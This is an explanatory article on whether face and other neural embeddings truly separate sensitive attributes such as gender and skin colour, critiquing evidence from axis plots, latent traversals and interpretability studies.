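# Checking whether a learned embedding separates gender, skin colour and other sensitive attributes

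## What it means to say that an embedding separates gender from skin colour

An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an image. A face recognition network, for example, turns a photograph into a few hundred numbers, and two photographs whose embeddings are close together probably show the same person. The recognition system usually stores one embedding of each enrolled person, called a template, and compares new photographs with it (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, *TEMPER*, 2026).

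Nobody decides in advance what each number in an embedding stands for, and a network trained only with identity labels still encodes other properties of the face. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found that such networks arrange faces by attributes such as hair colour, and even by the contrast of the photograph. The embeddings also contain information about gender and ethnicity. Researchers often claim that a model has separated these attributes, so that one number tracks gender and another tracks skin colour. They call such an embedding "disentangled", and the opposite "entangled".

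If an embedding separated these attributes, an auditor could read a person's gender presentation off one number and check whether a decision depended on it. A designer using a model that generates images from embeddings could change a face's skin colour without changing anything else. The most pressing use is removing sensitive information. Ethnic origin is a special category of personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Öztürk and colleagues point out that someone who steals a database of templates can infer it. If ethnic origin were held in one number, the operator could delete that number. Separation might also help with fairness. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) reason in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* that a classifier working from a separated embedding can learn to ignore the part that holds the sensitive attribute.

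### Axes and directions

A simple model might give each face only two numbers. The first runs from −1 for masculine to +1 for feminine presentation, and the second from −1 for light skin to +1 for dark. A dark-skinned woman would be at the point (1, 1) and a light-skinned man at (−1, −1). Each coordinate is an axis, a scale on which every face has a position.

A direction is any weighted combination of axes. For example, the sum 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second also places every face on a scale, one that mixes the two attributes. Each axis is itself a direction, with weight one on that axis and zero on the rest. An embedding of 512 numbers has 512 axes but infinitely many directions.

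A model can represent an attribute along a direction that is not a coordinate axis. In the best-known example, which Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) recall in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman" behaves like a gender direction. Shifting "king" along it leads to a point near "queen", whether or not any single coordinate represents gender. Saying that an embedding has a gender direction is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it has a gender axis, and papers do not always make clear which they have shown.

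### Five claims under one word

There was no agreed definition of disentanglement when Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, set out to supply one. Researchers disagreed even on whether an attribute should have one number or several. Their own definition requires only that each attribute have a block of coordinates to itself, with any choice of axes inside the block. Someone who writes that "axis 1 is gender, disentangled from skin colour" usually means more than that, and may mean any of the following:

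1. The axis predicts gender.
2. The axis carries no other attribute.
3. No other axis carries gender.
4. The remaining coordinates jointly reveal nothing about gender.
5. Changing gender presentation in an image moves only this axis.

Even in a tiny embedding, some of these five claims can be true while others are false. Let g be gender presentation, s skin colour and r the side from which the light falls. Each takes only the values +1 and −1, equally often and independently of the others. The table applies the five claims to the first coordinate of six invented embeddings.

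| Embedding | Axis predicts gender | Axis carries nothing else | No other single axis carries gender | Rest jointly reveals no gender | Changing gender moves only this axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (g, s) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, s) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (g + s/2, s) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (g, s, g) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| (g, r, r×g) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
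| (g, r×g) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

When a paper reports that an axis predicts gender accurately, the axis may still encode other attributes, such as skin colour. In the embedding (g + s/2, s), for example, the first axis places light-skinned men at −1.5, dark-skinned men at −0.5, light-skinned women at 0.5 and dark-skinned women at 1.5. A cut at zero predicts gender perfectly, but within each gender the position also reveals skin colour. In the embedding (0, s), the first coordinate is the same for every face, so it contains no information about skin colour or gender.

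Several of these properties have names in the literature. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call an embedding modular if each coordinate conveys information about at most one attribute, and compact if each attribute is associated with one or a few coordinates. Their third term, explicitness, describes how simply one can recover an attribute from the whole embedding, which is a looser requirement than predicting it from a single axis. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) records that other authors call modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness", so a high "disentanglement" score may concern only one of the five claims.

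Whether compactness is desirable is disputed. *Measuring Disentanglement* reports the argument that redundancy allows more equivalent solutions and so makes a model easier to train. Whether redundancy is a problem depends on how the embedding is used. In (g, s, g), the second copy of gender does not affect an auditor who reads the first coordinate, but an operator who deletes that coordinate to remove gender will still leave it in the third.

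Copies are easy to find by testing the coordinates one at a time. Gender information is harder to detect in the second and third coordinates of the embedding (g, r, r×g). The second is the side of the light. The third is +1 for women lit from one side and men lit from the other, so each coordinate is +1 for half the women and half the men. Neither alone helps predict gender, but their product gives it exactly. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) describes a version more likely to arise in practice, in which a clean set of axes is followed by a rotated copy of the same set. When there are many axes, each coordinate of the copy may contain little information about gender, although the copy as a whole contains all of it. The paper calls information synergistic if it appears only in combination, and redundant if it is present in two places.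 Common scores that compare coordinates singly or in pairs can miss both kinds when more than two coordinates are involved.

Öztürk and colleagues prove that the joint claim also has a hard limit in face recognition. In their data, each person has one gender label. If the remaining coordinates still identify the person, they also determine the label, so they cannot be independent of it. An embedding therefore cannot recognise people perfectly once gender has been removed, and a method can only give up some recognition accuracy to hide some of the gender information.

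In the last row of the table, (g, r×g), statistics and interventions give different results. Over a large collection of faces, the second coordinate does not predict gender, but it flips if the gender presentation in a single photograph is changed and the light is left where it is. Correlated attributes produce the reverse mismatch. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that when two attributes are statistically dependent, an axis exactly equal to the first still carries information about the second. If most of the women in a data set have light skin, a perfect gender axis predicts skin colour, even though changing the gender presentation in any one image would move only that axis.

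Shu and colleagues split the interventional idea into two properties. An axis is consistent with an attribute if it stays fixed while everything except the attribute changes. It is restricted to the attribute if all the other coordinates stay fixed while only the attribute changes. Neither property implies the other. In (g + s/2, s), for example, the first axis is restricted to gender but is not consistent with it, because it changes with skin colour. The two properties were nevertheless quite strongly correlated across 864 models that they trained on pictures of simple coloured shapes, and they suspect that this correlation has led researchers to treat a guarantee of one as a guarantee of both. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) gives a related warning about interventions on a model's internal features for concepts such as sentiment. Even if two concepts use parts of a model that do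 not interact, an intervention on one may change the other in the output, so only a comparison of the output before and after the intervention can establish independence.

### Uncorrelated axes that separate nothing

A common check on an embedding is to compute the correlations between its axes and to take values near zero as a good sign. A small calculation shows why this check fails. Let g and s now be full scales, each with mean zero. They are independent and have the same variance. Replace the embedding (g, s) by (u, v), where

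u = (g + s)/√2 and v = (g − s)/√2.

This is a rotation of the graph paper by 45 degrees, followed by a flip. For any two faces, write Δ for the difference between them on a scale. Then

(Δu)² + (Δv)² = ½(Δg + Δs)² + ½(Δg − Δs)² = (Δg)² + (Δs)²,

so every distance between faces is what it was before. A recognition system that compares faces by distance gives the same answers as before, and a training objective that depends only on distances cannot favour one version over the other. The covariance of the new axes is half the difference between the variance of g and the variance of s, which is zero. On every one of these counts (u, v) is as good as (g, s).

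But each new axis mixes gender and skin colour equally. The correlation of u with both g and s is 1/√2, about 0.71, so each attribute accounts for half of the variance of u. In the two-valued example, the dark-skinned woman moves from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) and the light-skinned man to (−1.41, 0), while the light-skinned woman and the dark-skinned man both have u = 0. Editing u changes both attributes, and deleting it leaves half of the variance of each. The embedding as a whole has lost no information. Since g = (u + v)/√2, a linear classifier with access to both coordinates recovers gender exactly.

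Uncorrelated axes are not evidence of separation, because principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to choose new axes for data, yields uncorrelated axes on any data set. In *β-VAE*, which also showed generated faces changing along a skin-colour axis, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) designed a score for disentanglement. They wrote that even independent axes need not line up with the attributes that produced the images, and that checking cross-correlations would not be enough.

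Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and checking for it sometimes reveals the rotation. Among the four two-valued faces, when u = 0, v must be 1.41 or −1.41, so u and v are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) attributes, this dependence disappears. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the general result that if the underlying factors are Gaussian, independent and of equal variance, any rotation of them produces exactly the same distribution of data, so no amount of data can identify the original axes. If the factors are independent but not Gaussian, the axes can be recovered as long as the data are a linear mixture of the factors. Photographs are not a linear mixture of gender and skin colour, and for the general case there are proofs that unlabelled images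 alone cannot determine the axes.

### Recovery by axis and recovery up to a mixture

The two embeddings in the calculation illustrate two kinds of recovery that the theory distinguishes. A model recovers attributes axis by axis if each coordinate is one attribute, apart from its order in the list and its scale. For example, (3s, −g) counts because the auditor need only relabel the axes. A model recovers attributes up to a linear mixture if its coordinates are A(g, s) for some invertible matrix A, so every coordinate may contain every attribute. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines both, along with an intermediate case in which each coordinate is a curved function of one attribute. It also notes that a common measure of success, the share of variance that a linear classifier or regression explains, is the same for axis-by-axis and linear-mixture recovery.

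Theory gives reason to expect the mixture. Reizinger and colleagues prove that ordinary training on a classification task recovers the underlying factors up to a linear transformation, assuming that images of each class scatter regularly around a central point. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) sets out demanding conditions for aligning each factor with its own axis. The factors must be non-negative and sparse, meaning that most are near zero for most images; the embedding must have exactly as many coordinates as there are factors; its values must be non-negative; and training must penalise large values. In simulations with ten random starts, all the set-ups recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a mixture, but only the combination of sparse factors and non-negative outputs went on to align with the axes, and it did so slowly. A typical face embedding has hundreds of coordinates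 with values of both signs, so this result gives no reason to expect a gender axis in it.

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how attributes mix in the embeddings of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They took CLIP's 512-number embeddings of the labelled face photographs in the FairFace collection and listed, for each attribute, the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting it. The gender and race lists shared 37 coordinates, where chance would give about 19.5. The age and race lists shared 20, about what chance would give, so not every pair of attributes overlaps as much as gender and race. The researchers then overwrote the 100 gender coordinates with neutral values. A linear classifier trained on the result still predicted gender with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% before.

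When they instead removed ten directions chosen for their power to predict gender, gender accuracy fell to 59.3%, where chance is 50%, and race prediction did not get worse. Gender in CLIP lies along directions spread over many coordinates. But the gender and race directions are not cleanly separate, since removing ten race directions also lowered gender accuracy to 68.3%.

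## How images are plotted along an axis, and what has been claimed from the plots

The experiments on CLIP required a large collection of faces labelled by gender and race. Papers about disentanglement often use pictures as evidence instead. A reader who sees a row of faces with men at one end and women at the other will probably accept that the axis represents gender. The two common kinds of picture are axis plots, which arrange real photographs in order of their values on one axis, and latent traversals, which are rows of images that a model generates as one axis changes while the others stay fixed.

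### Sorting real photographs

To make an axis plot, a researcher runs a set of photographs through the model and arranges them by the value of one coordinate of their embeddings. For example, if five faces have the values −1.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2 on the seventh axis, they appear in that order from left to right. The researcher then looks for a property that changes along the row. The method requires no labels and works for any embedding, including the templates of a face recognition system.

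The plot depends on which photographs the researcher includes. If the set contains few dark-skinned women, the plot gives little idea of where the axis places them. A set of thousands is too large to print in full. The researcher can print only the two ends, where the attribute is most obvious, but this leaves out most faces, which lie in between. Sampling the whole range includes them but makes a less striking picture.

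Spacing also affects what a plot appears to show. The five faces above form a clump of three between two outliers when plotted at their actual values, but look like a gradual progression when spaced equally in rank order. The axis uses only one dimension of the page, so the researcher also has to decide what the other dimension means, if anything.

Finally, researchers choose which axes to print. An embedding of 512 numbers yields 512 axis plots, and a paper has room for only a handful. If the researchers looked through all of them and printed the ones that seemed to match an attribute, the reader cannot tell from the figure how many others seemed to match the same attribute or a mixture of attributes.

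### Generating faces from a changed embedding

A latent traversal needs a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into an image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has both a decoder and an encoder, which compresses an image into an embedding, a short list of numbers. During training, a penalty pushes the values on each axis towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. β-VAE, designed by Higgins and colleagues, multiplies this penalty by β, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE. They set β to 250 for faces because they expected a heavy penalty to favour independent axes that match attributes.

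The researchers' embedding of a face has 32 axes. To traverse one, they use the encoder to turn a real photograph into 32 values, one per axis. They then replace the value on the chosen axis with a series of numbers rising in steps from −3 to 3, and leave the other 31 values unchanged. The decoder draws a face from each altered list, so each photograph gives one row of pictures. If every row goes from light skin to dark and nothing else changes, the axis looks like a skin-colour axis.

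The number of rows matters because an axis can act differently on different images. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) found that a β-VAE axis that changed the leg style of chairs did not seem to do so consistently for all chairs. This would not have been visible in a single well-chosen row. The values held fixed in a traversal can also be drawn at random instead of taken from a photograph, as they are for InfoGAN, another generative model.

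The range of the traversal also matters, because the decoder has to extrapolate beyond the values it was trained on. In a standard normal distribution, 99.7% of values lie between −3 and 3, so a traversal over that range stays mostly within the training values.

A traversal shows how the image changes when the value on one axis is changed. The claim that changing gender presentation moves only one axis is instead about how the embedding changes when the image is changed, and the two tests can give different results. In the embedding (g, s, g), changing the gender presentation in a photograph moves both the first and third coordinates. A traversal of the first coordinate leaves the third unchanged, so the decoder receives a pair of values that no photograph would produce, and there is no guarantee of what it will draw.

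Face recognition networks have no decoder, so the axis plot is the only one of the two pictures available for them unless someone trains a separate generator to draw faces from their templates.

### Context Embedding Networks

Kim, Mac Aodha and Perona (2018), in *Context Embedding Networks*, used axis plots to present an embedding of faces in which gender and skin colour each have an axis. The embedding is learned from people's judgements of which faces are alike. Earlier methods typically assumed that everybody judges by the same criteria, that the researcher knows the criteria in advance, or that the other images in view don't affect the judgement. Kim and colleagues dropped these assumptions. In their model, people attend to different attributes, and a set of faces that vary mostly in expression can lead someone to sort by expression.

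The researchers took 300 faces from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and had 94 workers sort them into groups, in grids of 24 faces at a time. The workers completed 620 grids. Each grid contains 276 pairs of faces, and the worker put each pair either in the same group or in different groups, so the 620 grids yield about 170,000 judgements of pairs. The average face appeared in about 50 grids, and there were enough judgements to cover every possible pair almost four times. The researchers named four attributes to the workers, including gender and skin colour, and gave the model four axes.

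The model assigns each face i a position x_i, a list of four numbers. For each grid it also estimates a list of four weights, a, which describe what the worker attended to. The distance between faces i and j in that grid is

‖a·(x_i − x_j)‖ = √(a₁²Δ₁² + a₂²Δ₂² + a₃²Δ₃² + a₄²Δ₄²),

where Δ₁ is the difference between the two faces on the first axis, and so on. Training adjusts the positions and the weights together, so that faces in the same group come out close and faces in different groups far apart.

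Psychologists have used weighted distances of this form for decades. In INDSCAL, which Carroll and Chang introduced in 1970, each person has a fixed non-negative weight for every axis (*A Comparison of Three Rational Initialization Methods for INDSCAL*). In Context Embedding Networks, the weights can vary by grid as well as by person.

The weights are what gives the axes a chance of lining up with attributes. A plain distance cannot favour (g, s) over the rotated embedding (u, v). Now suppose that a worker sorts one grid purely by gender. On the axes (g, s), the weights (1, 0) give the distance |Δg|, which is exactly what the grouping calls for. On the axes (u, v), with any weights a and b, the squared distance is

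a²(Δu)² + b²(Δv)² = ½(a² + b²)((Δg)² + (Δs)²) + (a² − b²)ΔgΔs.

The terms (Δg)² and (Δs)² always have the same coefficient, so the only way to remove skin colour from the distance is to set both weights to zero, which also removes gender. Therefore, no weighting of the rotated axes can reproduce a sorting by gender alone or by skin colour alone.

This depends on the weights differing between grids. If every worker always gave gender and skin colour equal weight, the model would reduce to a plain distance, which the rotation leaves unchanged. The weights do not have to be sparse, meaning zero on most axes. A worker who gives gender twice the weight of skin colour produces the squared distance 4(Δg)² + (Δs)², which in terms of the rotated axes is 2.5(Δu)² + 2.5(Δv)² + 3ΔuΔv. No weighting of u and v can produce the ΔuΔv term. Sparse weights make the constraint much stronger, since a single axis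 then has to account for a whole grouping, and they make it easy to see which axis goes with which criterion.

The axes match the criteria that workers used to group the images, which may not be the attributes the researcher describes. For skin colour, the workers' groups included "Indian, African, Asian". These are categories of ancestry, which people recognise partly from features other than skin colour, so an axis fitted to these groups may track those features too.

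Kim and colleagues supported their reading of the axes with three kinds of evidence. One is a figure for each axis, in which a face's horizontal position is its value on that axis and its vertical position is random. The random heights keep the faces from covering one another, and any vertical pattern is accidental. A reader can check whether men and women are at different ends of the gender axis. To check whether that axis is free of skin colour, the reader would have to look at women and men separately and see whether the darker faces in each group sit further along. A moderate shift of this kind is easy to miss when all the faces are mixed together at random heights.

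The numerical evidence is a confusion matrix, a table that compares the attribute a worker used to sort each grid with the axis the model weighted for that grid. The two matched for over 85% of grids for each of the four attributes. Guessing among four axes would give 25%, so this is good evidence that the model can infer from a grouping which attribute the worker was attending to. But the matrix does not directly test whether the embedding separates the attributes, because separation depends on the positions of faces and the matrix covers only the weights of grids.

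In the two-valued example, suppose the first axis is g + s/4. As with g + s/2, the position within each gender reveals skin colour. Two faces of the same gender are at most 0.5 apart, and two faces of different gender are at least 1.5 apart. This axis alone is therefore consistent with every sorting by gender, and the confusion matrix can be perfect. A score above 85% is as consistent with this embedding as with a clean one.

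The remaining evidence consists of t-SNE plots. t-SNE draws points with many coordinates in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. The plots combine all four axes, and their horizontal and vertical positions do not correspond to any of them. If dark-skinned women form a cluster in such a plot, the embedding as a whole holds information about gender and skin colour. How that information is divided among the axes does not affect the plot, because t-SNE works from the distances between points. It would produce the same clusters for (g, s) as for the mixed axes (u, v).

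Another limit is that the model cannot place a face it was not fitted on. It identifies each face by a number from 1 to 300 and looks up the four values stored under that number, without processing the photograph. The embedding of the whole collection is a table of 1,200 values. To add a new face, people must sort it among the others and the model must be fitted again. An auditor therefore cannot take new photographs, balanced by gender and skin colour, and see where the model places them.

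The axes therefore describe the judgements of people who had heard the names of four attributes, in a model with exactly four axes. The experiment is evidence that weighted distances can recover the criteria behind people's groupings, but it gives no reason to expect that a network trained on photographs, without such judgements, will keep gender and skin colour on separate axes.

### Faces from β-VAE and β-TCVAE

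β-VAE learned from the CelebA photographs themselves, without labels or human judgements. Higgins and colleagues showed three of its axes together in one figure of traversals. One changes skin colour. Another turns an elderly man into a younger woman, and the third changes the saturation of the image.

The figure is therefore evidence of a skin-colour axis, but the axis beside it changes age and gender together rather than gender alone, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers list it as "age/gender". The third axis is saturation. Raising it also changes how skin looks, so two of the three axes alter the pixels from which a viewer judges skin colour.

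Traversals can expose entanglement when it is severe. In the same paper, one axis of an ordinary VAE turned the head but also changed the expression, the gender and whether the person wore glasses. Another mixed emotion with hair style, skin colour and identity. The β-VAE axes for the same attributes looked much less entangled. An appendix adds traversals of every informative axis from many starting faces, which partly addresses the concern that the main figures show only the best examples.

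These are still judgements by eye. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β by eye too, from the traversals, when the data have no labels. On pictures of simple shapes, where they knew the attributes exactly, the values they chose this way closely matched those that scored best on a numerical measure. For faces, though, a researcher who follows this advice picks the model with the cleanest traversals, so those traversals are then weak evidence that the model separates the attributes. A heavy penalty also makes the pictures blurrier, and the model may stop representing attributes that change only a few pixels, which then stay the same in every traversal because the decoder no longer draws them.

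Chen and colleagues proposed a variant, β-TCVAE, that puts the extra weight only on the part of the penalty that measures how far the axes are from being jointly independent. Their main figure of faces shows four of the 15 attributes they report finding: baldness, face width, gender and moustache. It does not show skin colour, so it gives no evidence about whether gender is separate from skin colour.

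The traversals in this figure run up to six standard deviations from the mean. Only about two values in a billion on a standard bell curve lie further out, so few of the most extreme pictures correspond to any face in the data. The researchers chose this range because it brought out differences between the models. At the extremes, β-VAE had trouble drawing complete baldness or a narrow face, and its gender axis also changed attributes such as face width. The β-TCVAE gender axis kept more to features specific to gender. The two models might have looked more similar if the figure had shown only the range from −3 to 3.

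In the same figure, the traversal for face width covers only 0 to 6 and the one for moustache only −6 to 0, because each attribute appears in only one direction. The figure doesn't show how the face changes on the other side of the axis. For the comparison with β-VAE, the researchers picked the axes whose meaning seemed closest. This is reasonable because the axes of two models don't come in the same order, but it makes the comparison depend on one more judgement by eye.

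They concluded from these pictures that the model can generate rare kinds of face, such as bald women and women with moustaches. If it can, that is stronger evidence that it separates these attributes than a row of faces going from male to female. Because these combinations are uncommon in photographs, a model that had only learned which attributes occur together would tend to make a face more masculine when making it bald. However, the traversals show only what the decoder draws, not whether the encoder would place a real photograph of a bald woman at the matching point.

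The researchers were themselves dissatisfied with this kind of evidence. Their preprint, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), partly blames weak visual evaluation for the lack of strong evidence that independent axes are disentangled. It calls visual evaluation tedious and points out that it cannot measure how reliably a method works, since a traversal shows only one trained model. The preprint also plots the average value of each axis against each attribute, which is possible when the attributes of every image are known. For one model trained on simple shapes, these plots revealed two axes that both encoded rotation, as near mirror images of each other. A traversal of either axis alone would have looked like a clean rotation axis.

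### Axes that people named for themselves

In all three of these works, the researchers decided what the axes meant. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) instead asked people who did not know the axes' intended meanings to interpret them.

Their embedding, like that of Kim and colleagues, comes from judgements of similarity. For theirs, 1,645 people looked at three faces at a time and chose the one least like the other two, making 638,180 choices about 4,921 faces. They were given no attribute names, but were asked to ignore pose, expression, lighting and accessories. A network computes each face's position from its photograph, so it can also place faces that nobody has judged.

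The basic version of the model has no weights for individual people, so something else has to fix its axes. It measures the similarity of two faces by multiplying their values on each axis and adding the products, and rotation does not change this sum. But training also penalises negative values and large totals, which rotation can change. For example, rotating faces at (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which makes one value negative and raises the sum of each face's absolute values from 1 to 1.41. Zhou and Klindt found that factors align with axes under conditions that included non-negative values and a penalty on size.

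A second version adds a set of weights for each person, much as Context Embedding Networks do. When the researchers swapped these weights at random between people, the model's accuracy in predicting choices fell by about nine percentage points. A simple classifier given only the weights could also distinguish American from Indian judges well above chance. People from different backgrounds attend to different things in a face, so the interpretation of an axis plot may depend on which group a researcher asks to read it.

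Of the network's 128 axes, 22 took values clearly above zero, and the researchers made a large axis plot for all 22 rather than selecting the most convincing ones. Each plot is a grid of 100 columns, one for each percentile of the 4,921 faces, in descending order from left to right. Each column shows the five faces with the highest values in its percentile, so the grid displays about a tenth of the collection, spread evenly over the whole range.

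They then asked people to study each grid and write one to three descriptions of what changed along it. After quality checks, each axis had between 23 and 58 descriptions, which the researchers sorted into 35 topics, such as gender expression, skin colour and face shape. The most frequent topics matched well with the labels that existing attribute classifiers gave to the same faces. Because the viewers had no list to choose from, their agreement is better evidence that an axis is recognisable than a caption written by the researchers themselves. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changes along the axis, because people describe what stands out and may not notice a slight drift in skin colour along a grid that plainly goes from female to male.

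The researchers found separate axes that they read as "male" and "female", and others that they read as "black", "white", "east asian" and "south asian", rather than a single axis for gender and another for skin colour. Values cannot usefully go below zero, so no axis runs from masculine on the negative side to feminine on the positive side. The researchers also found axes for smiling and for neutral expressions, despite the instruction to ignore expression.

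In a further test, the researchers used 20 photographs of faces from outside the collection. Twenty people placed each face on each of the 22 unlabelled grids, above the column whose faces it most resembled, making 8,800 placements. Averaging the 20 placements per grid gave each new face a position on every axis, and so a complete embedding based on human judgments. The researchers used these embeddings to predict how similar each pair of the 20 faces should be, and compared the predictions with the similarities from the network's own embedding. The rank correlation was 0.83 for the basic model and 0.86 for the version with individual weights.

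This is the strongest use of axis plots among these works, because the viewers did not know what the axes meant and the faces were new to the model. They could not have placed the faces so well without seeing how the grids were ordered. However, the correlation covers all 22 axes together, so accurate placements on some grids can make up for poor ones on others, and there is no separate figure for the "male" axis or any other. The correlation also would not reveal whether an axis mixes attributes. If an axis combined gender with skin colour, and people used both to match new faces to its columns, their placements would agree with the network's and raise the correlation.

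Andrews and colleagues did check some axes one at a time. The Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits, includes ratings of how typical each face is of its gender, relative to other faces of the same race. Values on the relevant axes rose with these ratings. Because the ratings compare faces within a race, there is no obvious reason why this would happen on an axis that tracked only skin colour, but it could still happen on one that tracked gender and some skin colour.

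Eight of the 22 axes also have a correlation above 0.9 with at least one other axis, so each shares more than 80% of its variance with that axis. The researchers kept the penalty on size low because a higher one might have merged distinct attributes into one axis. Deleting one axis of a correlated pair would leave most of its information in the other, much as deleting one g from (g, s, g) would leave the other copy of gender.

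## How image plots mislead, and how to run them better

In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews and colleagues showed viewers 22 axes, and the viewers found something to describe on every one. How much this proves depends on how often people also find a pattern along an arbitrary direction. Two groups of researchers have tested this, one with images and one with sentences, and people found patterns most of the time.

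### Random directions also give coherent rows

A unit of a neural network is one coordinate of a layer's output, so findings about units apply to the axes of an embedding. Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the images with the highest values on it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether such images reveal anything special about the unit. For several units of a network trained on handwritten digits, they printed a row of new images with the highest values. Each row had a visible theme, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom. The themes were similarly clear when the researchers replaced each unit with a random direction, which combines all the units with random weights. They found the same with AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They concluded that units are no better than random directions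 for this kind of inspection, and they questioned whether networks separate attributes by coordinate at all.

The two-valued faces show how this can happen. On the direction 0.6g + 0.8s, dark-skinned women are at 1.4, dark-skinned men at 0.2, light-skinned women at −0.2 and light-skinned men at −1.4. The high end of the row therefore contains only dark-skinned women and the low end only light-skinned men. A viewer looking for gender will see women at one end and men at the other, although the direction gives more weight to skin colour. More generally, a trained network tends to place similar images close together, so the images furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and look alike.

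Szegedy and colleagues judged their rows by eye and knew which were random. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a better-controlled version with sentences. BERT is a language model that embeds a sentence as 768 numbers. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of an axis, the top of a random direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from axes, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. Sorting therefore groups similar sentences, but the axes did this no better than random directions. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random draws, so a pattern that only one viewer reports is very weak evidence.

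*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provides good evidence that axes can be special, using a measurement instead of a viewer's judgement. The team collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the image regions where its values were in the top 0.5% and compared these with the regions labelled with each concept. They scored each match by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together, and counted the unit as a detector of the concept if the score exceeded 0.04. When they applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, much as (u, v) rotates (g, s), the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

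The rotation loses no information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers of a network on rotated and unrotated values. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The original network's axes lined up with concepts even though its accuracy did not depend on that alignment.

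The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, while Network Dissection uses the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues show that these tests can disagree. The top images for one random combination of units consistently showed heads, but the combination matched heads less well over the full data set. A coherent row of images is therefore weak evidence about an axis. It would be better evidence if the axis clearly beat random directions on a test that uses all the images.

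Whether a network passes such a test depends on how it was trained. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in a version of AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer during training. Their results are for objects and scenes, and use a lenient threshold of 4% overlap. They do not show that a face recognition network has a gender axis. In the experiments on CLIP, gender was spread over many coordinates, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

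### The apparent meaning depends on the images

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that the same axis can seem to mean different things depending on which collection the sentences come from. On one axis of BERT, neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions all asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear interpretation of the axis and been confident in it. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per axis across four collections.

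The researchers trace this partly to the collections lying in different regions of the embedding, so the sentences furthest along an axis come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. Some patterns do hold in more than one collection. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less common along an axis. They found this trend in 27% of word-axis pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections, but only 7.4% of pairs showed it in both.

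The same thing happens with images and automatic labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to a scene-classification network, using two collections of labelled photographs called ADE20k and Pascal. The two collections gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 units. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. A unit's score for the label from the other collection was usually below the 0.04 threshold, which suggests that most of these units don't respond to both concepts.

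Directions can be as misleading as axes. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one direction to predict it in ADE20k and another in Pascal. The directions generally predicted their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers suspect this is because the datasets differ. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

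A collection of faces can mislead in the same way. Suppose an axis tracks make-up. In publicity photographs where most women and few men wear it, the axis plot will show women at one end and men at the other. With passport photographs of people without make-up, the order may have nothing to do with gender. A single set of images can also fit more than one label. For one AlexNet unit in the Network Dissection experiments, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk".

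Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets, while Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using images that resemble the model's training data. For an audit, the most relevant photographs are similar to those the system will process in use. A second collection from a different source then shows whether the interpretation still holds.

### Choosing axes and examples after looking

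With enough axes to choose from, chance alone will produce a convincing plot. Suppose that half the faces in a collection are women and that none of an embedding's 512 axes has anything to do with gender. The chance that the five highest faces on an axis are all women is 1/32, and so is the chance that the five lowest are all men. Since either end could be the female one, the chance of a perfect-looking gender axis is

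2 × 1/32 × 1/32 = 1/512.

On average, one of the 512 meaningless axes will separate the ten faces perfectly by gender. Printing ten faces at each end helps, but about three of the axes will still have at least eight women at one end and at least eight men at the other. A researcher who would also accept an axis for age, skin colour or smiling has several times as many chances to find a match.

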